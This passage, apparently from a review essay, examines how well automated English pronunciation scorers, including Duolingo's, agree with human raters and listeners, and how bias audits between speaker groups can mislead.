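The correlations have margins of error of about ±.02, so the new scorer's lead over the other software is not due to chance. How close it comes to human agreement is a little uncertain because the two contractors' .86 agreement includes the pilot set. On the main set alone, they agreed at .84.

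The comparison also favours the new scorer because it was trained on these raters' scores on these tasks, while GOP, Whisper and Microsoft's service were not. Some of its lead probably comes from matching how these raters apply this scale, which is useful to Duolingo but doesn't make the scorer better at judging pronunciation in general.

The result for speechocean762 supports this reading. When Cai and colleagues trained the same design on that dataset, the correlation fell from .82 to .71, about the same as the correlation for Whisper's confidence, which uses no pronunciation ratings. The drop of .11 is as large as the gap between GOP and Microsoft's prosody score, so training data can matter as much as the choice between different methods. Although the speakers, task and criteria all changed together, the drop shows that a good result on Mandarin speakers reading short sentences is weak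 evidence about a test in which people from many countries talk freely. Still, .71 is far from zero, so much of what the scorer learned from those readers carried over.

Two choices make the figures look somewhat better than they might in live use. The team left out samples that raters marked as too noisy or too short to judge, but a live test will receive such recordings. The team also fitted a curve that converted each scorer's output to the raters' scale before calculating kappa. This removes any overall harshness, which would otherwise lower kappa.

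All six authors work for Duolingo, which owns the test. They published unfavourable results, including bias against some groups of speakers, and they say the scorer's limitations need to be dealt with before it is used in the test. A similar result from researchers with no stake in the test would still be more convincing.

### The ceiling set by rater agreement

Cai and colleagues describe their scorer as nearly matching human raters. This makes .86 look like the most that any scorer could achieve, but the real maximum is higher. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, works it out for essay marking, and the same mathematics applies to speech. The starting point is that each rating is the sum of two parts:

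rating = true score + random error

The errors come from things like tiredness and carelessness. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from true scores:

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ variance of ratings

When two raters make independent errors of the same size, the correlation between them equals the reliability of one rating. A scorer that produced every true score exactly would correlate with a single rater at the square root of that reliability. If the reliability is .86, this correlation would be about √.86 = .93. It is higher than the correlation between two raters because only one of the two sets of scores contains errors.

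A scorer can agree with raters more closely than they agree with each other and still be far from perfect, especially if the raters disagree a lot. In Uto's simulation with the most careless raters, two raters agreed with each other at a kappa of only .48, but the true scores agreed with the average of the two at .80. Duolingo's scorer therefore has more room for improvement than the comparison with raters suggests.

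A speaker's true score is the average that a whole population of raters would give, so it can include a bias they share. If all of them deduct a point for a French accent, that deduction is part of the French speaker's true score, and a perfect scorer would make it too. Uto notes that the formula assumes independent errors and that the ceiling can be wrong if raters share a bias. Adding raters doesn't remove a shared bias, because averaging removes only the errors on which they differ.

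### Speech language models

The results for speech language models depend heavily on how researchers measure agreement. Wang and colleagues at Microsoft fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio and tested it on 2,410 private recordings of Chinese learners of English. For the accuracy of whole sentences, the Pearson correlation with raters was .90, but the rank correlation was only .62. The gap was similar for fluency, prosody and the total score.

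Wang and colleagues point out that the ordinary correlation assumes a straight-line relationship and roughly normal scores, while the rank correlation uses only the order. The two can be very different when most learners have similar scores and a few have much lower ones. Suppose raters and a scorer give eight learners these scores:

| Learner | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
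| Raters | 1 | 2 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 8.8 | 9.0 |
| Scorer | 1 | 2 | 8.6 | 8.2 | 8.8 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.4 |

The ordinary correlation is .99 because the scorer correctly separates the two very weak learners from the rest. The rank correlation is .62 because it puts the other six in almost random order. Something similar probably happened in the Microsoft study, whose raters followed the guidelines of the speechocean762 dataset. When Parikh and colleagues sorted the scores in that dataset's training half into five categories, over 80% of the labels were "Good" or "Excellent". A scorer like this could identify learners who need a lot of help, but it would be a poor basis for choosing between applicants who all speak fairly well.

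The .90 may also be somewhat inflated. Wang and colleagues' private data included over 20,000 recordings from more than 500 learners, and they split the recordings at random, so most of the test speakers were probably in the training data too. On speechocean762, where the test speakers were new, their best accuracy result was an ordinary correlation of .76 and a rank correlation of .70. For single phonemes, the ordinary correlation was only .38, compared with .61 for GOPT.

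Counting how often the model's scores come close to the raters' is an even more generous measure. When Parikh and colleagues asked Qwen2-Audio to rate speechocean762 without any further training, its scores for accuracy, fluency and prosody were within two points of the raters' scores for 87% to 90% of the sentences, but the correlations were between .05 and .21. On the scale of 0 to 10, raters had given more than 82% of the sentences over 6 for accuracy, so a program that gave every sentence 8 would also have been within two points at least 82% of the time. Parikh and colleagues warn that a margin of two points either way covers 40% of the scale.

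Results also depend on which human scores the system is compared with. In *Rubric-Guided Fine-tuning of SpeechLLMs*, Parikh, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues (2026) examined the separate scores of the five experts who rated speechocean762. Pairs of experts agreed only moderately, with an average kappa of .56 for accuracy and .50 for fluency and prosody. The researchers then trained Qwen2-Audio on all five experts' scores. Its correlation with the experts' average was .76 for accuracy, .85 for fluency and .84 for prosody, but its kappa with individual experts was only about .5.

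The trained model agreed with each expert roughly as well as the experts agreed with each other, and much better with their average, as Uto's mathematics would predict. However, it rarely or never gave the lowest scores or a 10. Raters seldom use the ends of the scale, so avoiding them barely lowers a model's overall agreement with raters, but the learners with the lowest scores most need an accurate result.

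The experts agreed with each other most on accuracy, but the model did better on fluency and prosody. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the timing of speech may be easier for software to measure than the quality of individual sounds.

Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, used an automated system to score 130 role-plays about part-time jobs by speakers from ten places in Asia. About 80 trained raters had scored each role-play, and Uehara used their average as the reference. The system's scores had a rank correlation of .82 with that average, compared with .73 for the median rater, and the system did better than 81% of the raters.

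This is a good result, but it is about fluency rather than pronunciation, and the standard was low, because any two of these raters agreed at only .39 on average. The system also isn't a speech language model. It combines five simple measures with the judgement of a language model that reads a transcript and some information about pauses but never receives the audio. Four of the five measures are about speed and pausing, and the fifth is a speech recogniser's confidence. Without the language model, the five measures reached .76. They also correlated at .74 with the raters' scores for intelligibility, although none of them measures a particular sound. Most of that correlation arose because good speakers tend to be good at everything. Among speakers with the same overall score, it was only .22. Uehara, who works for Aflo Technologies, used no ratings to set up the system, so it cannot have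 learned these raters' habits.

### What .82 means for one person

A correlation of .82 between automated scores and human ratings still leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one speaker. Suppose a university uses an automated pronunciation score to decide whom to accept, and sets the cut score at the average. If scores and ratings are jointly normal, a speaker whom human raters place 0.3 standard deviations above average, better than about 62% of test takers, has about a one in three chance of failing.

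The calculation assumes that both sets of scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the scorer is no harsher than the raters overall. It also assumes that the two sets are jointly normal, so the automated scores of speakers with the same rating follow a bell curve, and that the cut score is 0 for both.

Among speakers whose rating is 0.3, the average automated score is 0.82 × 0.3 = 0.246, and the standard deviation is √(1 − 0.82²) = 0.572. The cut score is 0.246 ÷ 0.572 = 0.43 standard deviations below that average, so if the scores are normally distributed, the scorer fails about 33% of these speakers.

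If a second human rater makes the decision instead, with a correlation of .86, the scores average 0.258 with a standard deviation of 0.510. The cut score is 0.51 standard deviations below that average, so the second rater fails 31% of the speakers. The table also shows results for GOP and for a stronger speaker, as well as the share of all test takers for whom the two decisions differ.

| Who or what decides | Fails a speaker rated 0.3 above the cut score | Fails a speaker rated 1.0 above it | Decisions that differ from the first rater's |
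|---|---|---|---|
| GOP (.66) | 40% | 19% | 27% |
| New scorer (.82) | 33% | 8% | 19% |
| A second rater (.86) | 31% | 5% | 17% |

The figures in Cai and colleagues' study are rank correlations, but the calculation treats them as ordinary correlations. Converting them first changes the results for the borderline speaker by about one percentage point.

Replacing the second rater with the new scorer makes little difference for speakers near the cut score. The main problem is basing a decision on one short sample, whether a person or a machine scores it. Some of the disagreements between the first rater and the scorer are also the rater's mistakes. A better scorer helps most with speakers who should pass comfortably. Among those rated one standard deviation above the cut score, GOP fails 19% and the new scorer fails 8%.

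Real tests use more than one speech sample, and pronunciation is usually only part of the result. Random errors partly cancel out over several tasks, but an error caused by the speaker's accent recurs in each one. Retaking the test won't help much if the same software scores it, whereas a different human rater might be more used to the accent.

### What raters reward

An automated scorer trained on human ratings learns to predict them, whatever the raters' reasons were. *Decoding How Articulation and Pauses Influence Pronunciation Proficiency in Korean Learners* (2026) analyses 114,494 recordings of 882 Korean learners reading English aloud. Two native speakers of English had rated how clearly each learner pronounced individual sounds, from 1 to 5. Learners who spoke faster and took shorter pauses got higher ratings, even after the researchers allowed for age, gender, proficiency band and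 the difficulty of the text.

The study does not prove that raters reward speed itself. Faster speakers may really have clearer consonants and vowels, and the proficiency bands were crude, since university students were placed by year of study. But the raters also gave higher ratings for harder texts, which should not improve anyone's pronunciation. The researchers suspect that the raters expected more of people reading difficult material, or that the tasks differed in some other way. A scorer trained on these ratings would probably learn to favour fast readers and hard texts, so a slow, careful speaker whom everybody understands could lose marks.

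Software can match raters fairly well using only basic information about the recording, the text and the speaker. In *Scoring L2 Pronunciation Without Synthesis*, Liu (2026) predicted the overall scores in speechocean762 from the length of the recording, the number of characters in the text, the speaking rate and the speaker's age. The predictions had a correlation of .63 with the raters' scores, compared with .60 for a version of goodness of pronunciation (GOP) on the same recordings.

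Liu also rebuilt an earlier scorer that hides pieces of a recording from a speech model and counts how many the model fails to fill in. The count's correlation with the human ratings was .62, but longer recordings have more pieces to get wrong. When Liu divided the count by recording length, the correlation fell to .03.

Other scorers measure more than length and speed. Liu's own method uses a text-to-speech model, which has learned how native speakers pronounce a text, and tests how much the correct text helps the model predict the learner's audio. These scores explained a further 11% to 12% of the variation in ratings beyond what seven simple properties of the recordings explained. Few studies include a check like this, and without one a correlation of .6 is hard to interpret.

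### Who is in the sample

Agreement also depends on how much the speakers differ in ability. It is much easier to rank a beginner and a near-native speaker correctly than two intermediate learners. If the scorer with a correlation of .82 were tested on a group whose ratings were only half as spread out, and its errors stayed the same size, the correlation would fall to .58.

Researchers often choose samples with a wide range of proficiency. Saito and colleagues built a scorer for comprehensibility and tested it on 100 people, from first-year students in Tokyo who had never lived abroad to long-term residents of Canada and ten native speakers. Its scores had a correlation of .82 with listeners' ratings, compared with .76 between listeners. Cai and colleagues also sought a wide range and included native speakers. This is a sensible way to test whether a scorer works across the whole scale,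 but agreement will be lower among applicants to one university course because they vary much less in proficiency.

Liu's results show that the correlation between automated scores and human ratings can vary widely within one dataset. Liu combined two text-to-speech models with Whisper and a phoneme recogniser. The combined score had a correlation of .76 with the human ratings across all 1,900 test recordings, but the correlation was .85 for adults and .48 for children.

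Each speaker had read 20 sentences, so Liu could also test whether the score identified a speaker's better and worse sentences. The correlation within speakers was only .34, partly because one person's sentences differ less from each other than different people's do, so the raters' errors matter more. But learners practising with an app mostly want to know whether this attempt was better than the last one, and a correlation across many speakers is little evidence of how well a scorer can judge that.

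A high overall correlation can also hide unfair treatment of a small group. Suppose French speakers are 5% of test takers, and the scorer marks them half a standard deviation lower than others with the same human rating. If nothing else changes, the overall correlation falls only from .820 to .815, which still rounds to .82. But a French speaker whose human rating is 0.3 standard deviations above the cut score now fails about two-thirds of the time, up from one-third.

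## Studies comparing scores with what listeners understand

An automated scorer can agree closely with human raters even if nobody has checked whether listeners understand the speakers. Researchers can check this by comparing the words listeners get wrong when transcribing speech with the words marked as mispronounced.

### Mispronounced words and missed words

The most detailed comparison is *Pronunciation accuracy and intelligibility of non-native speech* (2015), by Loukina, Lopez and colleagues at ETS. They took 143 one-minute answers from an English test, almost all by different speakers. They cut them into fragments of about eight words and played these in random order, so that listeners could not get used to an accent or follow the speaker's argument.

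For each fragment, five people in the United States wrote down what they heard. Five people then listened with the correct text in front of them and marked the words they considered mispronounced. Some people did both tasks, but the transcribing came first. The team left out words such as "the" and "of", which listeners often miss even in clear native speech. That left 5,423 content words, which the table sorts by majority verdict:

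| | Most listeners understood the word | Most listeners did not |
|---|---|---|
| Most markers accepted the pronunciation | 3,850 | 846 |
| Most markers marked it wrong | 330 | 397 |

If a scorer always matched the majority judgement of the people marking errors, a study comparing it with that judgement would report complete agreement. Yet most listeners had understood 330 (45%) of the 727 words it would flag, and it would fail to flag 846 (68%) of the 1,243 words that most listeners had not understood.

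The marks still gave some indication of which words listeners would miss. Most listeners missed 55% of the words marked wrong, compared with 18% of the words marked correct, so a learner who practised the flagged words would at least be working on words that listeners were more likely than average to miss.

The 68% also makes the scorer look worse than it would be. When Loukina and colleagues examined words that listeners missed although the markers had accepted them, the cause was often the wording. One speaker said "play band with their friend", and another said "he figure out the courses". In "some other shapes like the floral shapes", the grammar is fine, but "floral" is a fairly rare word and dozens of others would fit. A pronunciation scorer should not penalise any of these. But pronunciation probably matters more in such places, because a listener who cannot guess a word has to rely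 on its sounds alone.

The people who marked errors may also have been too lenient, because they knew what the speaker was trying to say. Both groups had rated the sound quality of the same recordings. A companion paper, *Expert and crowdsourced annotation of pronunciation errors for automatic scoring systems*, reports that all five people called the quality good for 83% of the fragments when they could read the text, but for only 40% when they had to transcribe. Knowing the words seems to make speech sound clearer, so raters who know which sentence a learner is reading may accept sounds that a listener without the text would not understand.

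### Single words and whole speakers

Loukina and colleagues found that the share of markers who accepted a word explained only 16% of the variance in how many listeners recognised it. When they averaged both measures over each speaker's whole answer, the correlation was much stronger, at .61.

Averaging probably explains much of the difference. Whether listeners catch a particular word depends on the words around it, how common it is and who is listening. Much of this variation cancels out over a whole answer. Suppose a speaker's general clarity accounts for 10% of the variance in whether listeners catch a word, and factors particular to that word account for the other 90%. The answers contained about 38 content words each. If these factors are independent from word to word, averaging 38 words shrinks their variance from 90 to 90/38 = 2.4, while the speaker's 10 stays the same. General clarity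 then accounts for 10/12.4, or 81%, of the variance between speakers' averages.

An app that colours single words red relies on the weaker link between scores and understanding, so it will often have learners practise words that everyone understood. Commenting only after the same sound had gone wrong in many words might not solve this, because it would mostly pick out consistent errors, such as a French speaker's "th", and Loukina and colleagues cite research in which listeners adapt quickly to consistent differences.

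A total score is better supported, but a correlation of .61 still leaves almost two-thirds of the variance between speakers unexplained. If the two measures are jointly normal, a test that passed the better half of speakers on pronunciation and one that passed the better half on intelligibility would give different results for about 29% of speakers.

ETS's expert raters had scored every answer for fluency, intelligibility and the effort it took to follow. Their scores had a rank correlation of .68 with the share of words the markers accepted and .59 with the share listeners understood. The difference of .09 across 143 answers could be due to chance, but a correlation of .59 is too low for expert scores to replace a count of the words people understood.

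People are poor at judging how intelligible a sentence was, even when they have just transcribed it. In *Assessing Intelligibility in Non-native Speech* (2023), Wei, van Hout and colleagues had 21 language teachers transcribe Dutch sentences read by L2 speakers and then rate each sentence's intelligibility from 0 to 100. The teachers got 79% of the words right but gave an average rating of 63, and the correlation between rating and accuracy was .33. The correlation would probably be higher if results were averaged over each speaker's sentences, because one transcription of one sentence is a noisy measure. Wei and colleagues conclude that the ratings captured comprehensibility rather than intelligibility.

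Scoring software may do worse than Loukina's human markers. In *Assessment of Non-Native Speech Intelligibility using Wav2vec2-based Mispronunciation Detection* (2023), Shekar, Yang and colleagues applied GOPT to classroom speech by more than 50 international teaching assistants at North American universities. They had trained GOPT on short sentences read aloud, from speechocean762. In a simple linear model, its scores explained only 2% to 4% of the variance in trained linguists' judgements of intelligibility. Models that also included the linguists' measurements of speaking rate, word stress and pauses explained 14% to 47%, although on different selections of recordings. More complex models explained almost 100%, which suggests that the team tested them on the same recordings used to train them.

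### Can a speech recogniser stand in for a listener?

Human transcription is slow and expensive, so developers often use a speech recogniser and calculate its word error rate:

word error rate = (words substituted + dropped + added) ÷ words in the correct text

If a learner reads "Please collect the papers by Thursday" and the recogniser returns "Please correct papers by Thursday", it has substituted one word and dropped another, so the word error rate is 2/6, or 33%.

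A speech recogniser can measure intelligibility only if it fails on the same words as human listeners. Derwing, Munro and Carbonaro (2000) set a stricter standard, arguing that the recogniser should also misunderstand those words in the same way. Inceoglu, Chen and Lim (2022), in *Assessment of L2 intelligibility*, tested this idea with Google's dictation software. Four Taiwanese students with fairly low proficiency read 48 single words with difficult vowels and 24 short sentences. Twelve native English speakers transcribed the same recordings as the software.

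The software and the listeners recognised similar shares of the words, but they often failed on different ones. The software recognised 41% of the single words and the listeners 39%. For words in sentences, the figures were 76% and 84%. Wrong vowels were the most common problem in the single words for both. The software disagreed with all 12 listeners on 46 of the 184 recordings of single words. Most pairs of listeners showed at least moderate agreement, but no listener showed more than fair agreement with the software.

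The software also ranked the four students in almost the opposite order from the listeners on single words. This is weak evidence against the software, because the listeners' scores ranged only from 36% to 41% and so barely separated the students. The results for individual sentences are more worrying. For two students, the software tended to do better on the sentences that listeners found easier (correlations of .69 and .56), but for the other two there was little or no such relationship (.10 and .02). Henderson reports generally consistent results from an extension of the study with four French speakers.

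Listeners understood 86% of the words in one Taiwanese student's sentences, but the software recognised only 71%. He said he would not keep using it for English because it sometimes failed to recognise his speech.

Speech recognisers have improved since then, but the error rates of more accurate recognisers may be a worse guide to how listeners judge speech. Won (2025), in *Assessing the efficacy of word error rate as a proxy for pronunciation*, compared six systems on 190 recordings of Korean primary-school children reading English aloud, which people had rated for ease of understanding and strength of accent. The large version of Whisper and Microsoft's Azure service made almost no errors, and their error rates were only weakly related to the ratings. A small version of Whisper and a mid-range system called HuBERT made more errors, but these were more closely related to the ratings.

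Some invented results for five children reading a ten-word sentence show how this happens:

| Child | Difficulty for listeners (1 = easy, 9 = very hard) | Errors by a weaker recogniser | Errors by a stronger recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| E | 8 | 5 | 1 |

The stronger recogniser gives A and D the same perfect result, although people have to work much harder to follow D. It is therefore less useful for telling D what to practise, even though it is better for dictation. Won's raters judged how hard the speech was to follow but did not transcribe it, so the study cannot show whether the best recognisers also identify words that people miss altogether.

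It seems better to use recogniser output beyond the final transcript than to keep a weaker recogniser deliberately. A weaker recogniser's errors would partly reflect which accents were in its training data, and replacing it with a newer one would raise learners' scores even if their speech had not changed. Azure's score for individual phonemes correlated moderately with the ratings in Won's study, even though its word error rate did not. Whisper's confidence also tracked human ratings fairly well in Duolingo's comparison of scorers. But the method matters, since a GOP scorer in Won's study showed no meaningful relationship with the ratings.

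In *Automatic recognition of second language speech-in-noise*, Kim, Chernyak and colleagues compared four speech recognisers with human listeners on L2 speech mixed with noise. Whisper was at least as accurate as the listeners, but its transcripts differed substantially from theirs, especially when the noise was loud. It could therefore estimate reasonably well how many words people would catch while being wrong about which ones.

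Timing may be part of the reason. *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* (2026) reports that changes in speech rate affect Whisper's error rate differently from how they affect human listeners. *You Sound a Little Tense* (2025) reports that Whisper does not use vowel length as L2 listeners do when a word is hard to predict. Both studies aimed to make computer-generated speech clearer, so they are only indirect evidence about learners. But many learners have trouble with rhythm and vowel length, and a recogniser that largely ignores these would miss problems that matter to listeners.

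### Scorers trained on listeners

Researchers can also train a scorer on how much listeners understood. Johnson and Kang (2017), in *Measures of intelligibility in different varieties of English*, recruited 60 listeners, ten each from the United States, England, India, South Africa, Mexico and China. The listeners transcribed absurd sentences, such as "gasoline is an excellent drink", read by 18 speakers from the same countries. The researchers trained a program to predict how much listeners understood, using 35 measures of speed, pausing, stress and pitch. Its predictions correlated at .76 with the listeners' results. The correlation was .82 on a second task, in which listeners filled in words missing from complete nonsense.

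These figures are probably too optimistic. Johnson and Kang seem to have divided recordings rather than speakers between training and testing, so the program could have learned to recognise the 18 speakers' voices. All the speakers were professors or graduate students who taught in English, and listeners transcribed at least 88% of every speaker's words correctly. The program also selected 11 measures for one task and 8 for the other, with only 2 in common. The two sets should have overlapped more if the program had found the features that make speech intelligible.

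A more recent method is trained on a listener's attempts to repeat learners' speech aloud. Geng, Saito and Minematsu (2025), in *A Perception-Based L2 Speech Intelligibility Indicator*, used 2,695 short recordings of 225 Japanese learners reading English. An American man repeated each recording with almost no delay, then did so again while looking at the text. If he stumbled over a word only the first time, he probably hadn't understood it by ear. Software compared his two attempts and mapped the differences onto the learner's recording, so nobody had to label sounds by hand.

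The researchers trained a model to convert a learner's speech into the American's repetition and to predict where he would stumble. They measured its success with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged words that really caused a problem) and recall (the share of problem words that the model flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

About seven in ten of the best model's flags were false alarms (precision 29.2%), and it missed about seven in ten of the problem words (recall 31.4%). Its F1 was 30.3%, compared with 28.0% for a standard recogniser, so training on the listener helped only slightly.

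Inaccurate labels may be part of the problem. Four years later, the American listened to a selection of the recordings again and held down a button whenever he could not identify the words. He confirmed only 46% of the problem words that the method had derived from his stumbles. He confirmed 43% of the words that the model flagged, so the model's flags were nearly as accurate as its labels. People may stumble because a recording is fast or their attention lapses, and they may repeat a word smoothly without being sure what it was.

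Researchers who study hearing have adapted speech recognisers in a similar way. *Transfer Learning from Whisper for Microscopic Intelligibility Prediction* (2024) describes training Whisper to predict the words that listeners report hearing in noise, instead of the words the speaker said. A developer with enough transcriptions by listeners could try this with learners' speech.

Few training sets contain listeners' transcriptions. Apps have traditionally tried to point out wrong sounds, so developers have paid experts, usually only one or two per recording because of the cost, to mark errors. Transcriptions need more people because listeners differ and nobody can transcribe a sentence afresh once they know it. This is especially a problem when many learners read the same text. Inceoglu and colleagues needed 12 different playlists so that no listener heard the same sentence twice, and Loukina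 and colleagues collected 8,835 transcriptions for less than two and a half hours of speech.

The ETS team recommends using transcriptions to train automated scorers. Transcribing requires no knowledge of phonetics, and ordinary listeners were more consistent when transcribing (kappa .43) than when marking errors (.30). Two experts who marked errors were slightly more consistent, at .49. But they flagged 29% of the words, while ordinary listeners flagged 12%, so a scorer trained on the experts' marks would probably be much harsher.

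In *Evaluating Automatic Pronunciation Scoring with Crowd-sourced Speech Corpus Annotations*, Hjortnaes, Dakota and colleagues (2024) tried using votes from Common Voice, a public collection of recordings that volunteers approve or reject, in place of marks made specifically for pronunciation. They found the votes a poor substitute.

### Which listeners should count

A scorer trained on one listener may not predict what others understand. Geng and colleagues also asked a Japanese learner of English and six L2 speakers from other backgrounds to mark the words they could not identify. The table gives the share of flagged words that each listener or group confirmed:

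| Who marked the words | Model trained on the American | Standard recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| The American | 43% | 41% |
| The Japanese learner | 28% | 33% |
| Six other L2 speakers | 32% | 38% |

The model did better than the recogniser only for the man whose behaviour it was trained on. A learner in Osaka who will mostly speak English with colleagues in Vietnam and Germany would get better feedback from the recogniser.

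Scores are more reliable when they come from more listeners. In Johnson and Kang's nonsense task, reliability was .96 with all 60 listeners and .71 with five, the number that Loukina and colleagues used for each fragment. Some pairs of listeners even had negatively correlated scores, at −.58 in the most extreme case. But scores from a large panel are still biased if the panel leaves out the people the learner will talk to.

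Listeners' experience with accents also affects how much they understand. Nearly two-thirds of the ETS listeners who answered a background survey had minimal contact with L2 speakers in daily life, and the random order kept them from adapting to any one speaker. The ETS figures therefore measure how well a stranger understands a speaker in the first few seconds. In *Talker-specific perceptual adaptation to second-language speech-in-noise*, listeners who had already heard an L2 speaker recognised more of that person's words in noise, so a colleague or classmate will usually understand more than the ETS figures suggest.

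L2 listeners could be less forgiving than native listeners of some accented sounds. Research cited in *Early versus Extended Exposure in Speech Perception Learning* found that, in noise, L2 listeners got less help from the rest of the sentence than native listeners did, or none at all. A native listener can easily work out "I tink so" from context, but an L2 listener who relies more on the sounds themselves may have more trouble, especially with a less common phrase. An international audience might not have understood some of the 330 words that Americans understood despite a marked error.

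The right panel of listeners therefore depends on what the score will be used to decide. For someone applying to answer emergency calls in Ohio, Americans with little experience of foreign accents are a sensible choice, because many callers will be like them and have no time to adapt. For a university applicant, the panel should include lecturers and students from several countries, who should have some time to get used to each speaker. If a test serves both purposes, its provider could train the scorer on both panels and report a separate score for each.

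## Statistical checks for bias between groups of speakers

Between July 2024 and June 2025, German speakers averaged 137 for speaking on the Duolingo English Test, which has a maximum score of 160. Vietnamese speakers averaged 90 and Japanese speakers 83. Michalowski, Cardwell and colleagues (2025), who report these figures in *Duolingo English Test*, warn that they are not evidence of bias. German is closely related to English, schools teach more English in some countries than in others, and people who choose to take a test are not typical of everyone who shares their first language.

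Group bias is a difference in scores between groups of speakers who have the same ability. Testing researchers call a true difference in average ability between groups "impact". A gap between two groups' average scores can include both, and comparing the averages alone cannot separate them.

Comparing a group's average scores across skills cannot establish whether the speaking score is biased. Vietnamese speakers averaged 107 for writing and 90 for speaking. The speaking score may be too harsh on Vietnamese accents, but the same gap could appear if Vietnamese schools taught writing much better than speaking. Hebrew speakers had the opposite pattern, averaging 116 for writing and 128 for speaking. To find bias, an auditor needs a separate measure of ability, so they can compare equally able people from different groups.

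### Comparing speakers who have the same rating

The usual measure of ability is a human rating. Cai and colleagues used one to check the scorer they had built for Duolingo, along with the scorers they compared it with. They fitted this equation:

score = b0 + b1 × group + b2 × rating + error

"Group" is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. The term b2 × rating accounts for differences in ability, and b1 is the average difference in score between members and non-members with the same rating. If b1 is clearly different from zero, the scorer treats the group differently than the raters did. Cai and colleagues put scores and ratings on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a b1 of −0.15 means that members score 0.15 standard deviations lower than non-members with the same rating.

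Even a b1 of −0.15 matters near a cut score. It raises the chance of failing from 33% to 43% for a speaker rated 0.3 standard deviations above a cut score set at the average.

The team checked 16 groups, defined by gender, operating system and language family. They found minimal bias by gender. Every scorer tested gave Windows users lower scores than Mac users with the same ratings, and the gap was largest with the new scorer. The new scorer was also biased against two language families.

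The language result needs some caution because the team made many comparisons. They counted a gap as potential bias if one that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Even with a perfectly fair scorer, two or more of the 13 language groups would meet that threshold about 14% of the time, if the comparisons were independent.

Kwako, Wan and colleagues (2022) made 14 comparisons by gender and home language in *Using Item Response Theory to Measure Gender and Racial Bias*, a pilot study of 9,505 short answers by young American schoolchildren. Five comparisons were significant at the 5% level, but none met the stricter threshold the researchers had set to allow for the number of comparisons, so they reported no significant bias. The result for Vietnamese speakers narrowly missed, with a p-value of .0025 against a threshold of .0018. A stricter threshold reduces spurious findings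 but makes real bias easier to miss.

### How a scorer learns a shortcut

The Windows gap probably has several causes. Mac hardware is standardised, while Windows computers have many different microphones, and the Windows recordings were slightly noisier, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 29 decibels against 31 for Mac. Poor audio can lower a score directly. This would explain why the gap also appeared in scores from Microsoft's service and in Whisper's confidence scores, since neither system was trained on Duolingo's ratings.

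In the new scorer's training data, Windows users had an average rating of −0.14, compared with 0.34 for Mac users. Cai and colleagues treat the operating system as a rough indicator of wealth, so Mac users may have had more English lessons. Whatever the reason for the gap, a scorer trained on these recordings can predict the ratings better by detecting the sound of a cheap microphone and lowering the score.

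The arithmetic is simple. Suppose the speech itself explains two-thirds of the variation in ratings, which is about what a correlation of .82 implies. The best prediction then gives two-thirds of the weight to the speech and one-third to the average of the speaker's group. If two learners speak equally well, and the speech alone suggests a rating of 0.3, the predictions are:

Mac user: ⅔ × 0.3 + ⅓ × 0.34 = 0.31

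Windows user: ⅔ × 0.3 + ⅓ × (−0.14) = 0.15

In this calculation, the Windows user's score is 0.16 standard deviations lower because of the computer they used. Predictions that take the computer into account are closer to the ratings over the whole dataset than predictions from speech alone, so training pushes the scorer towards them. The real effect is probably smaller, because the calculation assumes that the scorer can always tell which computer a person used. Noise alone would be a poor guide to this, since the two groups' average noise levels differ by only 2 decibels and the recordings within each group typically vary by 7.

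Cai and colleagues also note that their data contained about 2.5 times as many Windows recordings as Mac recordings, and they suggest evening out the numbers. That may not be enough, because the calculation above uses the difference between the group averages, not the number of recordings. With equal numbers and the same averages, the shortcut would work just as well. Adding noise to copies of the Mac recordings should help more, because the data would then include the same voice and rating with both good and bad audio.

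According to Duolingo's *New research in Language Learning*, the company has since done both. It also added more accented speech to the training data and now uses an updated scorer in its test. The post gives no new values for b1, so outsiders cannot tell how well these changes worked.

Cai and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the language bias. Their example is speakers of Indo-Aryan languages, such as Hindi, Urdu and Bengali, who had an average rating of −0.127, compared with 0.009 for everyone else. This gap is less than a third of the one between Windows and Mac users, and by the same arithmetic it would lower scores by at most 0.05. An effect that small would be hard to detect with 93 Indo-Aryan speakers, so something else probably contributed. Cai and colleagues mention that the speech recogniser and the phoneme model may work less well for some accents.

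Random error in the ratings can also make a fair scorer look slightly biased. Among people with a rating of 0.3, Windows users are more likely than Mac users to have been rated above their true ability, because their group's average is lower. A scorer that measured true ability would therefore give these Windows users slightly lower scores than the Mac users. If the ratings have a reliability of .86, b1 would be about −(1 − 0.86) × 0.48 = −0.07 even if the scorer were fair.

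### Bias that the scorer shares with the raters

A more serious problem arises if the raters themselves are biased. Suppose raters take 0.3 standard deviations off for a French accent that causes listeners no trouble, and the scorer has learned to do the same. A French speaker whose ability is 0.5 gets both a rating and a score of 0.2. The regression compares this speaker with other people rated 0.2, who also score 0.2. Their scores don't differ, so b1 is zero and the scorer passes the audit.

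Leaving random error aside, b1 is the scorer's bias minus the raters' bias:

| Raters' deduction for the accent | Scorer's deduction | b1 | What the audit suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 | Bias against French speakers |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | No bias |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | A smaller bias than the real one |
| 0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Bias in favour of French speakers |

In the last row, the scorer is perfectly fair but appears in the audit to favour French speakers. A developer who adjusted the scorer to remove this apparent bias would add the raters' prejudice to it.

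The bias in the second row does considerable harm. French speakers who deserve a rating 0.3 standard deviations above the cut score receive, on average, a rating exactly at the cut score, so the scorer fails half of them instead of a third.

To detect bias that an automated scorer shares with its human raters, an auditor needs a measure of ability that does not come from those raters. Kwako, Wan and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Does BERT Exacerbate Gender or L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment?*, a study of 15,000 American pupils who were learning English and had taken a state test of all four skills. They matched pupils on reading, writing and listening, then compared the speaking scores of Spanish speakers with those of nine other L1 groups. Human raters had scored the speaking answers, and the researchers trained BERT, a text-only language model, to predict those scores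 from automatic transcripts.

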